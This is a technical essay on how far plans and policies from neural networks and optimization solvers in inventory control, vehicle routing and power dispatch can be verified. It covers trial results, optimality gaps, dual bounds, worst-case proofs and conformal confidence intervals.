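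Training probably produces targets that depend mostly on expected demand, as the designers intended. An operator can test this by giving the network the same product with different stock levels and checking whether the target changes, although each test covers only the situation tried. Hiding the stock from the part of the network that sets the target would restore the guarantee that the target doesn't depend on stock. It would also rule out some good policies, since the best order can depend on when the deliveries in transit will arrive.

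### The training objective and Alibaba's results

The textbook objective for inventory assigns one cost to each unit of unmet demand and another to each unit left over. Alibaba cannot see how many more people would have bought a product after it sold out, so it uses two other measures. The stockout rate is the share of days on which a product runs out. Turnover time is average stock divided by average daily sales, or roughly how many days a unit stays in the warehouse.

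In the version Xie and colleagues report, cutting the stockout rate by one percentage point counts about as much as cutting turnover time by two days. A policy that cut turnover time by three days and raised the stockout rate by one point would therefore count as an improvement. One cannot tell from the network's output whether a store manager would agree.

Training replays 90 days of history for about 50,000 products. A second network learns to estimate the losses that follow from an order, and training adjusts the policy toward orders with lower estimated losses. Alibaba aims to retrain the policy every month and a half, so findings about one version may not hold for the next.

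Xie and colleagues report three sets of results:

| Period | Products on the new policy | Comparison | Stockout rate | Turnover time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10% of imported products | the other 90%, before and after | 0.83% lower | 9.53 days shorter |
| April 2025 | all imported, 87% of domestic | a simulation of the old policies | no clear difference | 1 day shorter (imported), 2 days (domestic) |
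| July–August 2025 | all imported | the same months in 2024 | not noticeably worse | 20% shorter |

The 2024 pilot has the largest effect in days, but Alibaba chose products with serious inventory problems for it. Such products often drift back toward normal on their own, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. The April comparison covers far more products but depends on how well the simulation reproduces the old policies. Alibaba estimates from this comparison that it holds 350 million RMB less stock, which saves about 13.3 million RMB a year in capital costs. The summer comparison does not control for other changes between the two years. Together, the results make a good case that DeepStock beats what Alibaba used before, at least on average.

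### Amazon's field trials

Amazon has tested its learned buying policies more rigorously. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) reports a 26-week trial in which Amazon randomly assigned 10,000 products to either a learned policy or its existing system. Random assignment avoids the selection problem in Alibaba's pilot. The learned policy reduced inventory by 12%, plus or minus 6 percentage points, with no clear difference in revenue.

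Amazon's network outputs the order quantity directly, which makes its policy harder to interpret than the other company's, although Amazon's had the better trial. Madeka and colleagues avoided a target level because order-up-to rules are known to be suboptimal when delivery times vary and customers who find an item sold out buy elsewhere.

Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues (2024), in *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics*, give the inventory reduction in the same trial as 15.2%, which is within the earlier margin of error. They also report two trials of a newer policy, trained in a simulator that included suppliers who send only part of an order or split it into several shipments. The reward (sales revenue minus the cost of purchases) rose by 3.5% in one trial and 2.7% in the other. Inventory also rose, by 11.1% and 3.3% respectively, whereas the older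 policy had earned about the same as the existing system with less stock.

Software can round each order to the supplier's case sizes and minimum quantities before sending it. An operator can check the rounding on each order, just as they can check a solver's plan.

### What good averages leave open

Madeka and colleagues also prove how much a test on historical data can say about a policy's average reward. Suppose someone fixes a policy in advance and tests it on *n* independently sampled products over *T* weeks. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured average differs from the true one by at most

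*T* × (highest weekly reward − lowest weekly reward) × √(ln(2/δ) / 2*n*).

For 80,000 products and 95% confidence, the square root is about 0.005, so the average is accurate to about half a percent of the widest possible range. That range can be large when some products sell far more than others. The proof assumes that products are independent and that the company's orders don't affect demand, prices or delivery times. A port closure that delays thousands of products at once would violate the independence assumption.

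Rare failures are also hard to detect from an average. If half of the 10,000 products in the first Amazon trial used the learned policy, the trial covered about 130,000 weekly decisions. Even if none of them was badly wrong, the true failure rate could, by a standard rule of thumb, be as high as 3 in 130,000. At that rate, a company making a million such decisions a week would expect about 23 bad ones.

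Trials compare a policy with its predecessor, which may be poor. Xie and colleagues note that DeepStock's gains were larger on domestic products partly because the old policy there was more naive. To measure how far policies fall short of the best possible rule, they used small artificial problems in which they knew how demand arises and could compute that rule. On one of these, three training methods combined with the target formula produced policies with losses 3%, 8% and 26% above the minimum. Nobody can make the same calculation for Tmall, because the true pattern of demand there is unknown.

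A partial substitute is to use a solver, once a season is over, to compute what a buyer with perfect foresight would have earned. In a faithful model, no policy could have earned more. In one of Madeka and colleagues' simulations, the best learned policy earned 79% of that amount and a standard order-up-to rule earned 65%. The learned policy's 21% shortfall combines poor decisions with unavoidable uncertainty about future sales, and the calculation can't separate them.

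An operator can test only a tiny fraction of the situations a policy might meet. If each of DeepStock's 190 context numbers could take just two values, there would be more than 10⁵⁷ combinations. Researchers can look for sensible patterns in the situations they test. Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, found that learned policies reproduce many known features of optimal ones. A typical feature is buying less as stock rises. A pattern that holds in every test can still fail elsewhere, whether by accident or because someone planted a backdoor, a hidden response to a rare input. Ruling out such failures requires a proof that covers whole ranges of inputs.

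### Legal moves and good routes

Developers can use action masking to prevent a routing network from taking illegal steps. Many routing networks build or change a plan one step at a time. They give each possible step a score *s* and choose it with a probability proportional to eˢ. Masking sets the score of every illegal step to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero.

Suppose that three customers could come next on a van's route, with scores of 2, 1 and 3, and that the third customer's goods would not fit. Without a mask, the network would choose the third customer about 67% of the time. With a mask, it would choose the first customer about 73% of the time, the second about 27% and the third never. The masking code, which a person can inspect, guarantees that the third customer is never chosen, and this holds for any network.

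A policy can take only legal steps and still fail to produce a complete plan. Suppose two vans can each carry 30 cases, and four customers order 20, 20, 10 and 10. If both small orders go into the same van, the other van has room for only one large order, and the second large order fits in neither. The mask has to exclude steps that lead to such dead ends, or the system needs a way to undo earlier steps.

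When masking does produce a complete plan, the plan can still be bad. Ardali and Knapp (2026), in *Dynamic Multi-Depot Vehicle Routing with Online Requests*, tested nine methods on a problem in which new requests arrive while the vehicles are already on the road. With four vehicles and 30 requests, there are up to 120 vehicle-request pairs to choose from, and a mask excludes the illegal ones. The cost adds up the distance driven, 0.1 for each minute a customer waits and 2 for each change to a planned stop. These are the averages over 20 scenarios:

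| Method | Illegal assignments | Requests completed | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest feasible request | 0 | 100% | 346 |
| Four learned policies | 0 | 100% | 431 to 442 |
| Random choice among legal steps | 0 | 100% | 1,036 |

Random choice passes the feasibility check as well as any other method, but its cost is three times that of the best one. The nearest-feasible rule, which takes only a few lines of code, had the lowest cost in 18 of the 20 scenarios and was faster than every method except random choice.

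This study is weak evidence about learned routing in general because the instances were small and artificial and the networks were small. Developers had first trained the networks to imitate other simple rules, which cost more than the nearest-feasible rule. Ardali and Knapp also compared the policies with a solver, but they gave it only one second per decision and did not record its optimality gaps, so the study provides no evidence about plans with a proof. It does show that an operator who checked only feasibility would have had no reason to prefer any of the nine methods.

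### Gaps measured against another heuristic

Papers on neural routers usually report a percentage gap between the network's routes and reference routes. As with heuristics, this is an optimality gap only if the reference routes are proven optimal. *A First Guess Is Rarely the Final Answer* (Irazusta Garmendia, 2026) uses both proven and unproven references to test NICO, a network that improves a complete route by repeatedly replacing two of its links.

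For the traveling salesman problem with up to 1,000 cities, the reference tours are optimal ones from the exact solver Concorde. NICO's tours through 1,000 cities were on average 1.13% longer than the optimal tours. At 2,000 cities, Concorde did not finish within 24 hours, so the reference was a tour from the heuristic LKH-3, which does not guarantee optimality.

For problems with several vehicles of limited capacity, the reference plans come from hybrid genetic search, with a time limit of 20 to 300 seconds per instance on the main test sets. Exact methods are of limited help because the neural tests go up to 1,000 customers. *NCO4CVRP* (Dihan, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading exact method solved all the classical instances with up to 200 locations in reasonable time. At 1,000 customers, NICO's plans were 8.98% worse than the references. Irazusta Garmendia points out that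 the references are not always optimal. Where they are not, the reported gaps understate how far the plans are from optimal.

The size of the understatement depends on the optimal cost, which nobody knows. If a network's plan costs 109 and the reference costs 100, the reported gap is 9%. If the cheapest plan actually costs 97, the true gap is 12.4%. A proved lower bound of 95 would show that the true gap is at most 14.7%, even if the optimum is unknown. The reference alone gives no such limit, however good the heuristic that produced it.

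Even a true gap describes only the instances in the test. Irazusta Garmendia ran three older learned methods on larger problems than the 100-city ones on which their developers had trained them:

| Method | Gap at 100 cities | Gap at 1,000 cities |
|---|---|---|
| 2-opt DRL | 1.07% | 36% |
| NeuOpt | 0.36% | 1,229% |
| DACT | 1.89% | 1,725% |
| Greedy 2-opt (no learning) | 7.85% | 10.7% |

Greedy 2-opt makes the best available two-link swap until no swap shortens the tour. At 100 cities, all three learned methods beat it easily, and there was no sign in those results of the failure at 1,000 cities. NICO avoids this failure partly because ordinary code calculates exactly how much each swap would save and adds that to the network's score.

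Testing also revealed weaknesses in NICO. Without further training, it did worse than greedy 2-opt on 200-stop problems with clustered stops and real road distances, with a gap of 4.15% compared with 3.61%. A short round of training on road data reduced NICO's gap to 0.77%.

### A plan is not a policy

The solver can prove its plan optimal and the network can't, which seems to be a clear advantage, but the proof covers only one instance. A policy is a rule for every situation that may arise. A company that reruns a solver each morning is also following a policy, and the daily proofs don't show that this policy is good.

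Suppose a shop buys a perishable product for $2 and sells it for $10. Customers want either 20 or 80 units a day, with equal probability, and the shop throws away what it doesn't sell. Each morning, a solver plans for the average demand of 50 and proves that ordering 50 units is optimal in its model, with a profit of $400. In practice, an order of 50 earns $100 when demand is 20 and $400 when demand is 80, for an average of $250. An order of 80 earns $40 or $640, for an average of $340. Over a year, the shop earns about $33,000 less by following the solver's plans than it would by ordering 80 units every day, even though each plan is proven optimal in the solver's model.

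The solver's proof is correct in this example, but it covers only a model in which demand is 50. With a model that includes both levels of demand, the solver would find the better order of 80, since any order *q* between 20 and 80 earns 100 + 3*q* on average.

A benchmark in *gym-invmgmt* (Barati and Hu, 2026) shows the same effect on a larger scale. It simulates supply chains over 30 periods, by default with three factories, two distributors and one retailer. Each method makes decisions in 22 scenarios that differ in supply network, demand pattern and what happens to unmet orders. A method's score is its profit as a percentage of the profit of a reference with perfect foresight. "Informed" methods know the process that generates demand, but not the actual future demand.

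| Method | Share of reference profit |
|---|---|
| Stochastic program, informed | 95% |
| Best learned policy, informed | 75% |
| Stochastic program, not informed | 66% |
| Linear program, informed | 58% |
| Linear program, not informed | 49% |

Both programs use a solver to make a new plan in every period. The linear program plans for average demand, as the shop does, while the stochastic program plans for several possible futures at once. With the same information, the best learned policy's results fall between those of the two programs. It makes all its decisions for a run in about 0.2 seconds, while the informed stochastic program takes nearly 8.

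In eight scenarios, the reference profit is a good estimate rather than a proved limit, because shortages drive customers away and future demand therefore depends on earlier decisions. The ranking of the methods also depends on the scenarios. One policy, trained to imitate expert decisions, earned 95% of the reference profit when demand was steady but only 33% when demand had trends, seasons and shocks.

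Part of the apparent asymmetry between solvers and networks therefore comes from comparing a single plan with a rule for all situations. Comparing like with like gives a different picture:

| | Solver | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | feasibility check, often a bound | feasibility check, a bound only if another program supplies one |
| The rule over a year | simulations and trials | simulations and trials |

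The solver still has two advantages. Its assumptions are written down, so a planner can find the line that sets demand to 50 and object to it, whereas a network's assumptions are spread across its parameters. An exact solver can also compute a new bound for each instance, which shows whether the plan is close to optimal even when the instance is unlike any it has solved before. The network's average performance on past instances may not apply in that case.

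## Bounds and proofs for learned policies

Researchers have found several ways to supply the bound that a learned policy usually lacks. Many of these researchers study economic dispatch, the problem of deciding how much each power station should generate to meet demand at the lowest cost. Dispatch resembles the two-depot example, with power stations in place of depots and consumers in place of stores. But it is easier than routing, so the results may not fully carry over.

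### Prices from a second network

By weak duality, any prices that pass the check in the two-depot example prove a lower bound, wherever the prices came from. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025) uses this fact to attach an optimality gap to every plan a network produces. One network produces a plan and a second produces prices. Ordinary code repairs both to make the plan feasible and the prices valid, then computes the gap. If the gap exceeds a threshold the user has set, an exact solver takes over.

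The same repair works in the two-depot example. Suppose the second network proposes a price of 4.2 at store 1 and 5.1 at store 2. These prices exceed the cost of three of the four links, so they prove nothing yet. The code can correct them by charging for each pallet that leaves a depot. A charge of 0.2 at depot A and 0.1 at depot B is just enough to bring every link into line, and the bound becomes

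50×4.2 + 50×5.1 − 60×0.2 − 60×0.1 = 447.

If the first network proposed the plan that costs 450, the gap is 3/447, or 0.7%, and a system with a 1% threshold accepts it. If it proposed the plan that costs 500, the gap is 11.9% and the solver takes over. Poor prices give a loose bound, so they can cause the system to reject even the optimal plan. A badly trained network therefore wastes time, but it cannot make the system accept a plan whose true gap is above the threshold.

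In dispatch, the code repairs a plan by moving every power station's output toward its maximum or minimum until the total matches demand. The model allows overloaded power lines at a high penalty, so they do not make the plan infeasible. Training requires no solved examples because the networks learn by reducing the gap.

Klamkin and colleagues tested the system on three grids, the largest of which has 9,241 connection points and is based on the European transmission system. The test set of 240,000 cases represents one day in hourly steps under 10,000 scenarios. On the largest grid, a conventional solver needs 711 seconds with the work spread over 24 processors, while the two networks take 0.64 seconds on one graphics processor. The speed-up of the whole system depends on the threshold:

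| Largest gap allowed | Speed-up over the solver |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 64 times |
| 1% | 925 times |
| 2% | 1,113 times |

At a 2% threshold, the system is about as fast as the networks alone, so very few cases can have gone to the solver. Stricter thresholds can remove most of the benefit. On the smallest grid, networks trained for a 1% threshold made the system only 1.9 times as fast as the solver when the threshold was 0.5%. Training for the largest grid took 70 minutes, about six times as long as solving the test set conventionally, so the method saves time overall only for an operator with many similar cases to solve.

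### Worst cases over a range of inputs

The gap for each plan is available only once the case arrives, but before relying on a network, an operator may want to know how bad its plans can get. In *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) treat this question as an optimization problem. A solver searches a range of inputs for the one on which the cost of the network's plan exceeds that of the cheapest plan by the most.

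To do this, the solver needs the network written as constraints. Many networks consist of copies of one simple unit, which computes a weighted sum *h* of its inputs and outputs *s* = max(0, *h*). A yes-or-no variable can represent this unit exactly. In the two-depot example, suppose that store 2 may need between 40 and 60 pallets, and that a tiny network has one unit with *h* = need − 50. The network sends 50 − 2*s* pallets from depot A to store 1 and the other 2*s* from depot B, which costs 1 more per pallet. It therefore overspends by 2*s*. If *y* is 0 or 1, these constraints describe the unit:

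- *s* ≥ 0 and *s* ≥ *h*
- *s* ≤ *h* + 10·(1 − *y*)
- *s* ≤ 10·*y*

The constraints force *s* to equal *h* when *y* is 1 and to equal 0 when *y* is 0. A solver that maximizes 2*s* finds an overspend of 20 when store 2 needs 60 pallets, and proves that no need in the range produces a larger one. If all the needs in the range are equally likely, the average overspend is only 5.

The cheapest plan also changes with the input, but Chen and colleagues prove that the solver doesn't need a nested optimization problem to find it. The solver can compare the network's plan with any feasible plan, because maximizing the difference in cost makes it choose the cheapest one.

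For a grid with 118 connection points, the solver finished within a minute. The proven worst case was an excess cost of about $6,200 when only individual demands could vary, by 5% each, and about $69,100 when overall demand could also vary by 20% in either direction. For a larger grid with 1,354 points and the same 20% range, six hours of computing showed only that the worst case was between $0.58 million and $236 million.

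Chen and colleagues also verified a network that chooses which items to load into a limited space, which is closer to logistics. With 50 items, the proof took 11 minutes when the item values and the capacity could vary by 10%. At 20%, it did not finish in six hours. With 80 items, the solver needed 100 minutes for a 5% range and ran out of time at 10%. The main obstacle is the number of yes-or-no variables. *Scalable Mixed-Integer Optimization with Neural Constraints via Dual Decomposition* (2025) points out that an exact description of a network can add thousands of them.

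Reviewing this study and two similar ones, Klamkin and colleagues conclude that worst-case gaps are often orders of magnitude larger than average ones. A network with an average gap below 1% can have a gap above 100% on some input within its normal range. They think rejecting a network for this reason is too pessimistic, because their own system would detect the bad plan and call the solver. This argument is good for dispatch, where the solver always finishes quickly, but weaker where the solver may be slow.

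A worst-case proof also applies to only one version of a network and one range of inputs. A company that retrains its policy every month and a half, as Alibaba aims to do, would need a new proof each time. The proof usually relies on a floating-point solver's report, without a certificate. Gokavarapu (2025) designs a verifier that would record every step for an independent checker in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, but offers only a plan for testing it.

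### Confidence intervals for the optimal cost

Some proved bounds are too loose to be useful. *Tightening Optimality Gap with Confidence Through Conformal Prediction* (Li, Klamkin and colleagues, 2025) offers tighter bounds that are likely, but not certain, to hold. It uses conformal prediction to estimate from past cases where the optimal cost probably lies between the proved bound and the plan's cost.

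Suppose a plan costs 1,000 and the proved lower bound on the optimal cost is 900, a gap of 11.1%. The operator has also solved 99 earlier cases exactly and knows how far the optimal cost was above the bound in each. The tenth smallest of these distances is 60. If today's case comes from the same source as the others, its distance is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 10% chance of being below 60. The operator can therefore be 90% confident that the optimal cost is at least 960 and the gap at most 4.2%, without knowing how the network works or how demand arises.

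On three power grids, Li and colleagues' 90% intervals were 2.2 to 3.8 times narrower than the proved ones. For the largest grid, the average width fell from 3.9% of the optimal cost to 1.0%, and the intervals contained the true optimum in 89.7% of test cases.

The 90% coverage is an average over all cases, and coverage can be much lower for some groups of cases. An earlier version of the method covered only about half of the 5% of cases with the tightest proved bounds. It moved the ends of every interval inward by a fixed amount, so a narrow interval could disappear. Li and colleagues solved this by leaving the narrowest intervals unchanged.

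The guarantee lapses when new cases stop resembling the calibration data. If the 99 earlier cases come from ordinary weeks and today's case comes just before a major holiday, its rank among them can't be assumed to be random. The distance could then be below 60 much more often than one time in ten, and an operator couldn't tell this from the interval. The proved bound of 900 would still hold. An operator can check for this problem by continuing to solve a random sample of current cases exactly and counting how often the intervals miss the true value.

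Reusing the same data for several purposes also weakens the guarantee. Li and colleagues use the same cases to calibrate their interval and to choose the narrowest of its four versions, which lowers the guaranteed coverage by a little over one percentage point with 10,000 cases. The effect is stronger in learned stock policies. On one artificial problem, Xie and colleagues' policy performed 1.2% better on validation data than a benchmark given the true pattern of demand, but 7.1% worse on test data.

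### Charging for foresight

Comparing a stock policy with a buyer who has perfect foresight, as in Amazon's simulation, is unfair to the policy. *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (Brown, Smith and Sun, 2010) describes a fairer comparison, in which an imaginary planner sees the future but incurs a penalty for using that knowledge. With a suitable penalty, the planner's lowest average cost, including the penalty, is a lower bound on the average cost of any real policy.

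Suppose a warehouse sells pallets for two days. Demand is 0 or 10 pallets on day 1 and 0 or 4 on day 2, with equal probability. Each morning the warehouse orders stock, which arrives at once, and only then learns the day's demand. Each pallet left over in the evening costs 2, and each pallet short costs 5. Customers wait for missing pallets, and after day 2 the warehouse can return surplus pallets or buy missing ones at the purchase price. All policies therefore have the same purchase cost, so the calculation can ignore it.

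A learned policy raises the stock to 8 pallets on day 1 and to at least 4 on day 2. On day 1, it ends with 8 pallets left over or 2 short, at an average cost of 13. On day 2, the average cost is 12 if the 8 pallets are still there and 4 if they are not, for an overall average of 8. The policy therefore costs 13 + 8 = 21 on average over the two days.

A planner who knew both demands would order exactly the right amounts and pay nothing. This gives a bound of 0, which is valid but useless. With the charge, the planner no longer pays each day's actual cost, but the average cost of its stock level over the two demands that were possible that day:

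| Stock after ordering | 0 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost on day 1 | 25 | 19 | 13 | 10 |
| Average cost on day 2 | 10 | 4 | 12 | 16 |

If the planner foresees a demand of 10 on day 1, it stocks 10 pallets at a cost of 10, then 4 on day 2 at a cost of 4, for a total of 14. If it foresees no demand on day 1, its lowest possible total is 19 + 4 = 23, from stocking 4 pallets and keeping them. Stocking 10 would leave all 10 there the next day and bring the total to 10 + 16 = 26. The average of 14 and 23 is 18.5.

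No policy can cost less than 18.5 on average, for two reasons. The charge is the difference between the average cost and the actual cost of a stock level. For a policy that cannot see the day's demand, this difference averages out to zero, so the charge leaves the policy's average cost unchanged. The planner could also copy the policy's orders, so its lowest cost cannot be higher than the policy's. For any policy π:

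average cost(π) = average of [cost(π) + charge(π)] ≥ average of [lowest possible cost + charge].

The learned policy is therefore at most 2.5/18.5, or 13.5%, above the best possible cost. This example is small enough to solve exactly. The best policy stocks 10 pallets on day 1 and costs 20, so the true gap is 5%. The bound is below 20 because the planner still benefits from knowing how much stock it will carry into day 2. Brown and colleagues prove that some charge always makes the bound equal to the best possible cost, but finding that charge can require knowing the optimal costs in advance.

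Even a simple charge can give tight bounds. Brown and Smith (2022), in a tutorial also called *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, applied the charge used here to four five-period stock problems with known optimal costs. It raised the bounds from between 41% and 94% of the optimal cost to between 98% and 100%. Unlike a solver's certificate, these bounds have a small sampling error, because they are averages over 10,000 simulated demand sequences.

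Comparing a policy's orders with the planner's can also show what is wrong with the policy. In one problem where demand could drop without warning, Brown and colleagues saw that a simple policy tended to order more than the planner did, and they used this to design a better policy that accounted for the possible drop. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2020) automate such improvements in *Information Relaxation and A Duality-Driven Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Programs* and apply their procedure to stock control with delivery delays and customers who don't wait.

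A network can supply the charge, much as a second network supplies prices in dispatch. *DeepMartingale* (2025) trains one for problems of deciding when to stop, such as when to exercise a financial option. *Duality and DeepMartingale for High-Dimensional Optimal Switching* (2026) adds a learned policy. The best achievable value then lies between the policy's result and the learned bound, apart from sampling error. As with prices, the bound is still valid if the network is poorly trained, though it is looser.

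These bounds all depend on a model of demand. If the simulated customers differ from the real ones, a policy that comes close to the bound in simulation may still perform far below the best possible in the warehouse. When the gap is wide, the operator also can't tell whether the policy is poor or the penalty used to compute the bound was badly chosen. Brown and Smith describe a study of joint pricing and stock decisions in which policies came within a few percent of the bound, but the gaps grew as deliveries took longer.

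### From power grids to routes and stock

Most of the evidence for the first three methods comes from power dispatch. Dispatch is a linear program, but many logistics decisions involve whole numbers, for which prices alone can leave a gap. In the truck example, two perfect networks would still leave a gap of 2.9%, so a system with a 1% threshold would send this case to the solver every time.

When a solver splits cases to close this gap, learned prices can provide a quick bound for each case. In one test from *Learning Valid Dual Bounds in Constraint Programming* (2024), on a problem with 30 variables, learned prices gave looser bounds than the usual method, so the search went through 159 cases instead of 41, but it took 1 second instead of 7.

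Two other conditions would have to hold in routing. First, an infeasible plan must be easy to repair. The dispatch model merely penalizes an overloaded power line, but a late van can be harder to fix. Second, the fallback solver must finish in time. In dispatch, it needs less than a tenth of a second of processor time for an average case on the largest grid, but an exact solver may not finish at all on a delivery problem with 1,000 customers.

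Learned Lagrangian multipliers do give valid bounds for the traveling salesman problem. The bound comes from a 1-tree, which joins all the cities except one into a network without loops, then connects the last city by two links. Every tour is also a 1-tree, so the shortest 1-tree is never longer than the shortest tour. Each city then gets a multiplier, a number added to the length of every link that touches the city. A tour touches each city twice, so the length of every tour increases by exactly twice the sum of the multipliers. Subtracting this amount from the length of the shortest 1-tree under the new lengths gives a valid bound for any multipliers, so learned ones need no repair. In an example from *Learning Lagrangian Multipliers for the Travelling Salesman Problem* (2023), the shortest tour has length 62, and suitable multipliers raise the bound from 50 to 59. The paper's neural network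 learns to propose such multipliers.

*DualCert* (2026) uses the same idea on 1,000 problems with 1,000 cities each. It takes under 10 seconds per problem, and its tours are on average 0.06% longer than those of the heuristic LKH-3. A separate program recomputes each lower bound from the original distances. However, the bounds cover only tours within a candidate graph, a short list of promising links, so on their own they do not rule out a shorter tour that uses other links. The certificate for the 85,900-city tour included a proof that the excluded links could not lead to a shorter tour.

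For problems with several vehicles, *Imperfect Is Perfect* (2026) uses the prices a trained model assigns to customers to compute a valid bound, with one exact search for the route that violates those prices most. The bound holds however bad the prices are, but the search is a difficult optimization problem.

Researchers have already applied the foresight method directly to stock control, where it mainly requires a realistic demand model. Some simple stock rules also have guarantees that don't depend on simulation. *Approximation Algorithms for Dynamic Inventory Management on Networks* (2025) proves that, under a mild condition on costs, a specially designed order-up-to rule costs less than 1.618 times as much as the best possible policy. *Improved Asymptotic Approximation Guarantees for Continuous-Review Lost-Sales and Dual-Sourcing Inventory Models* (2026) improves on an earlier guarantee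 of 1.79 times the optimum for two other stock models, assuming that the average rate of demand is known. A factor of 1.6 or 1.8 is a loose limit for a business, but no comparable proof covers a network like DeepStock's.

### How much of the asymmetry remains

For single plans in linear problems, such as shipping pallets from depots to stores, little difference remains between solvers and learned policies in how well their plans can be verified. An operator can require the same price list from a neural network as from a solver and check it with the same program. The difference is still large in routing. An exact solver can keep splitting cases until the gap between the plan's cost and the bound closes, but learned prices cannot prove a bound tighter than the relaxation's. The largest routing problems also have no fast fallback.

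A solver has no special advantage over a learned network when it is used as a policy. A foresight bound applies equally to a network and to a company that reruns a solver every morning, and in both cases the bound is only as good as the demand model. Simple rules with proved guarantees offer stronger assurance than either, although they may cost more in practice.

Past averages and conformal intervals offer little protection on days unlike any before, so an operator worried about rare failures should ask for a bound with each plan, whether a neural network or a solver produced it.

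## AI that guides the search or reformulates the problem

Developers also put learned components inside the solver. *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Exact Classical Solvers* (Kimiaei, Kungurtsev and Olimba, 2025) surveys models that choose which variable to split on, which case to examine next, which extra constraints to add and how to set the solver's parameters. The solver still carries out the search and produces the bound.

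A certificate protects an operator more here than anywhere else in a hybrid system. Bad advice can slow the search or change which of several acceptable plans the solver returns, but a checker that compares the final plan and bound with the original model will still catch a false claim of optimality. The checker has to use the original model because some components remove options or rewrite the model before the solver starts.

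### Where to split and where to start

In the truck example, only one variable had a fractional value, so the solver could split only on that one. A large model can have thousands of fractional variables, and splitting on the wrong ones makes the search much longer. A poor choice also lengthens the certificate but doesn't make it false, because a checker doesn't use the reasons for the splits.

*LLM4Branch* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a large language model to write splitting rules. Each rule is a short program that scores every candidate variable, and the solver splits on the one with the highest score. The language model proposed a program, a separate procedure tuned the program's numerical constants, and the results on eight practice instances went into the next prompt. After 200 rounds, Hou and colleagues ran SCIP with the best rule, with a limit of one hour per instance.

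On large instances of choosing which depots to open, the new rule took 512 seconds on average, compared with 675 for SCIP's default rule. On large auction instances it was slower, taking 245 seconds compared with 222. The rules differed most on 80 hard instances of a network problem. Within an hour, the default rule solved 27 of them, the new rule solved 39, and strong branching, a human-designed rule that tests every candidate split before choosing one, solved 1. Whenever two of these rules both finish, they should reach the same optimal cost, apart from rounding errors.

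A component can also give the solver a complete plan to start from. *Handling Customer Preferences in Last-Mile Location-Routing* (2026) does this with a plan from a heuristic, and a trained network could supply one instead. The solver treats the starting plan as the best so far, skips cases that cannot beat it, and replaces it if it finds a cheaper one. In the two-depot example, the solver would replace a starting plan that costs 500 with one that costs 450. It would keep a starting plan that already costs 450, so the component could determine whether depot A sends its ten spare pallets to store 2.

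Even an optimal starting plan may save little time, because it does not come with a proof that it is optimal. According to *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026), branch and bound often finds an optimal plan long before it can prove that it is optimal.

Parameters need more care than splits. If a component can change the solver's stopping gap from 0.01% to 5%, the solver will display "optimal" for much worse plans. An operator who reads only the solver's status will miss this, though recomputing the gap from the plan and the bound would reveal it.

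### Options removed from the search

Suppose a component recommends excluding the link from depot A to store 1, perhaps because past plans rarely used it. The solver drops the link and finds that the cheapest remaining plan sends 50 pallets from depot B to store 1 and 50 from depot A to store 2, at a cost of 500. A price of 5 per pallet at both stores proves that no plan without that link costs less.

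| | Restricted problem | Full problem |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the plan | 500 | 500 |
| Bound | 500 | 450 |
| Optimality gap | 0% | 11.1% |

The proof is correct for the restricted problem, but a checker with the original model would reject it because the price of 5 at store 1 exceeds the cost of 4 on the missing link. The plan passes every feasibility check, since the original model allows depot A to send nothing to store 1. An operator who checks only feasibility and the solver's reported gap would see nothing wrong.

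Developers accept this risk because restricting the problem saves a lot of time. Pramita and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark*, trained a policy to decide which of 51 power stations should run in each of 72 hours. They then fixed the decisions the policy was most confident about and let a solver make the rest. This made the solver 3.8 to 8.5 times faster. The plans typically cost 0.10% to 0.25% more than the best solution, and the worst cost 1.1% more. When they fixed the same number of decisions using a policy that had only learned to imitate the solver's plans, the worst plan cost 8.9% more. The solver's own gap would not include these losses, because it is calculated for the problem with those decisions already fixed.

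Wrong restrictions can also rule out every feasible plan. If the component ruled out both links to store 1, the solver would correctly report that the restricted problem is infeasible, although the full problem has many feasible plans. *Apollo-MILP* (2025) describes a less restrictive method, in which the solver searches a neighborhood around the predicted values and can correct some of them. This finds feasible plans more often but gives the solver more to search. The solver's bound still applies only to the neighborhood.

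*Machine-learning-based arc selection for constrained shortest path problems in column generation* (2022) uses a trained model to remove links from a delivery network. The algorithm then repeatedly looks for a new route that costs less than the combined current prices of the customers on it. When it finds none in the reduced network, it returns to the full network and continues there. It stops only when the full network has none either, so the final prices give a bound for the full relaxation.

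The review *Learning for routing* (2025) describes a model that removes links before Concorde starts. Without a proof for each removal, Concorde's result, like DualCert's bounds, covers only the remaining links.

An operator who doesn't know what a component removed can compute a bound from the full model's relaxation, which usually takes far less time than the full search. In the two-depot example, the bound is 450, which is enough to reveal the problem. With whole-number decisions, there may be a gap like the 2.9% in the truck example, and a restriction that costs an operator 1% or 2% could go unnoticed within it.

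### Rewritten models

AI systems can also rewrite a model to make it easier to solve. If an error makes the new model too loose, it can produce an illegal plan, which the feasibility check against the original model will catch. That check can't detect an error that makes the model too tight, because the plans are still legal even though the bound is false, as happened with the missing link.

In *FLARE*, Robbins, Lawless and colleagues (2026) found errors in both directions. A model for choosing disaster-relief hubs required a single hub to serve each region, but a supposedly equivalent, faster version omitted this rule. Suppose hub 1 costs nothing but takes 2 units of time, hub 2 costs 1 and takes no time, and the time limit is 1. The original model has to use hub 2, at a cost of 1. The faster version takes half the supplies from each hub, for an average time of 1 and a cost of 0.5.

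Robbins and colleagues also examined 43 extra constraints written by a language model in an earlier system, EvoCut, and found that 5 excluded legal solutions. Three were wrong only for tours of two or three cities, which hardly matters in practice. The other two, for a tiling puzzle, had more serious errors. EvoCut had accepted a constraint if adding it did not change the optimal value on a small set of test instances. Robbins and colleagues tried a similar comparison on the three faulty tour constraints and detected none of the errors.

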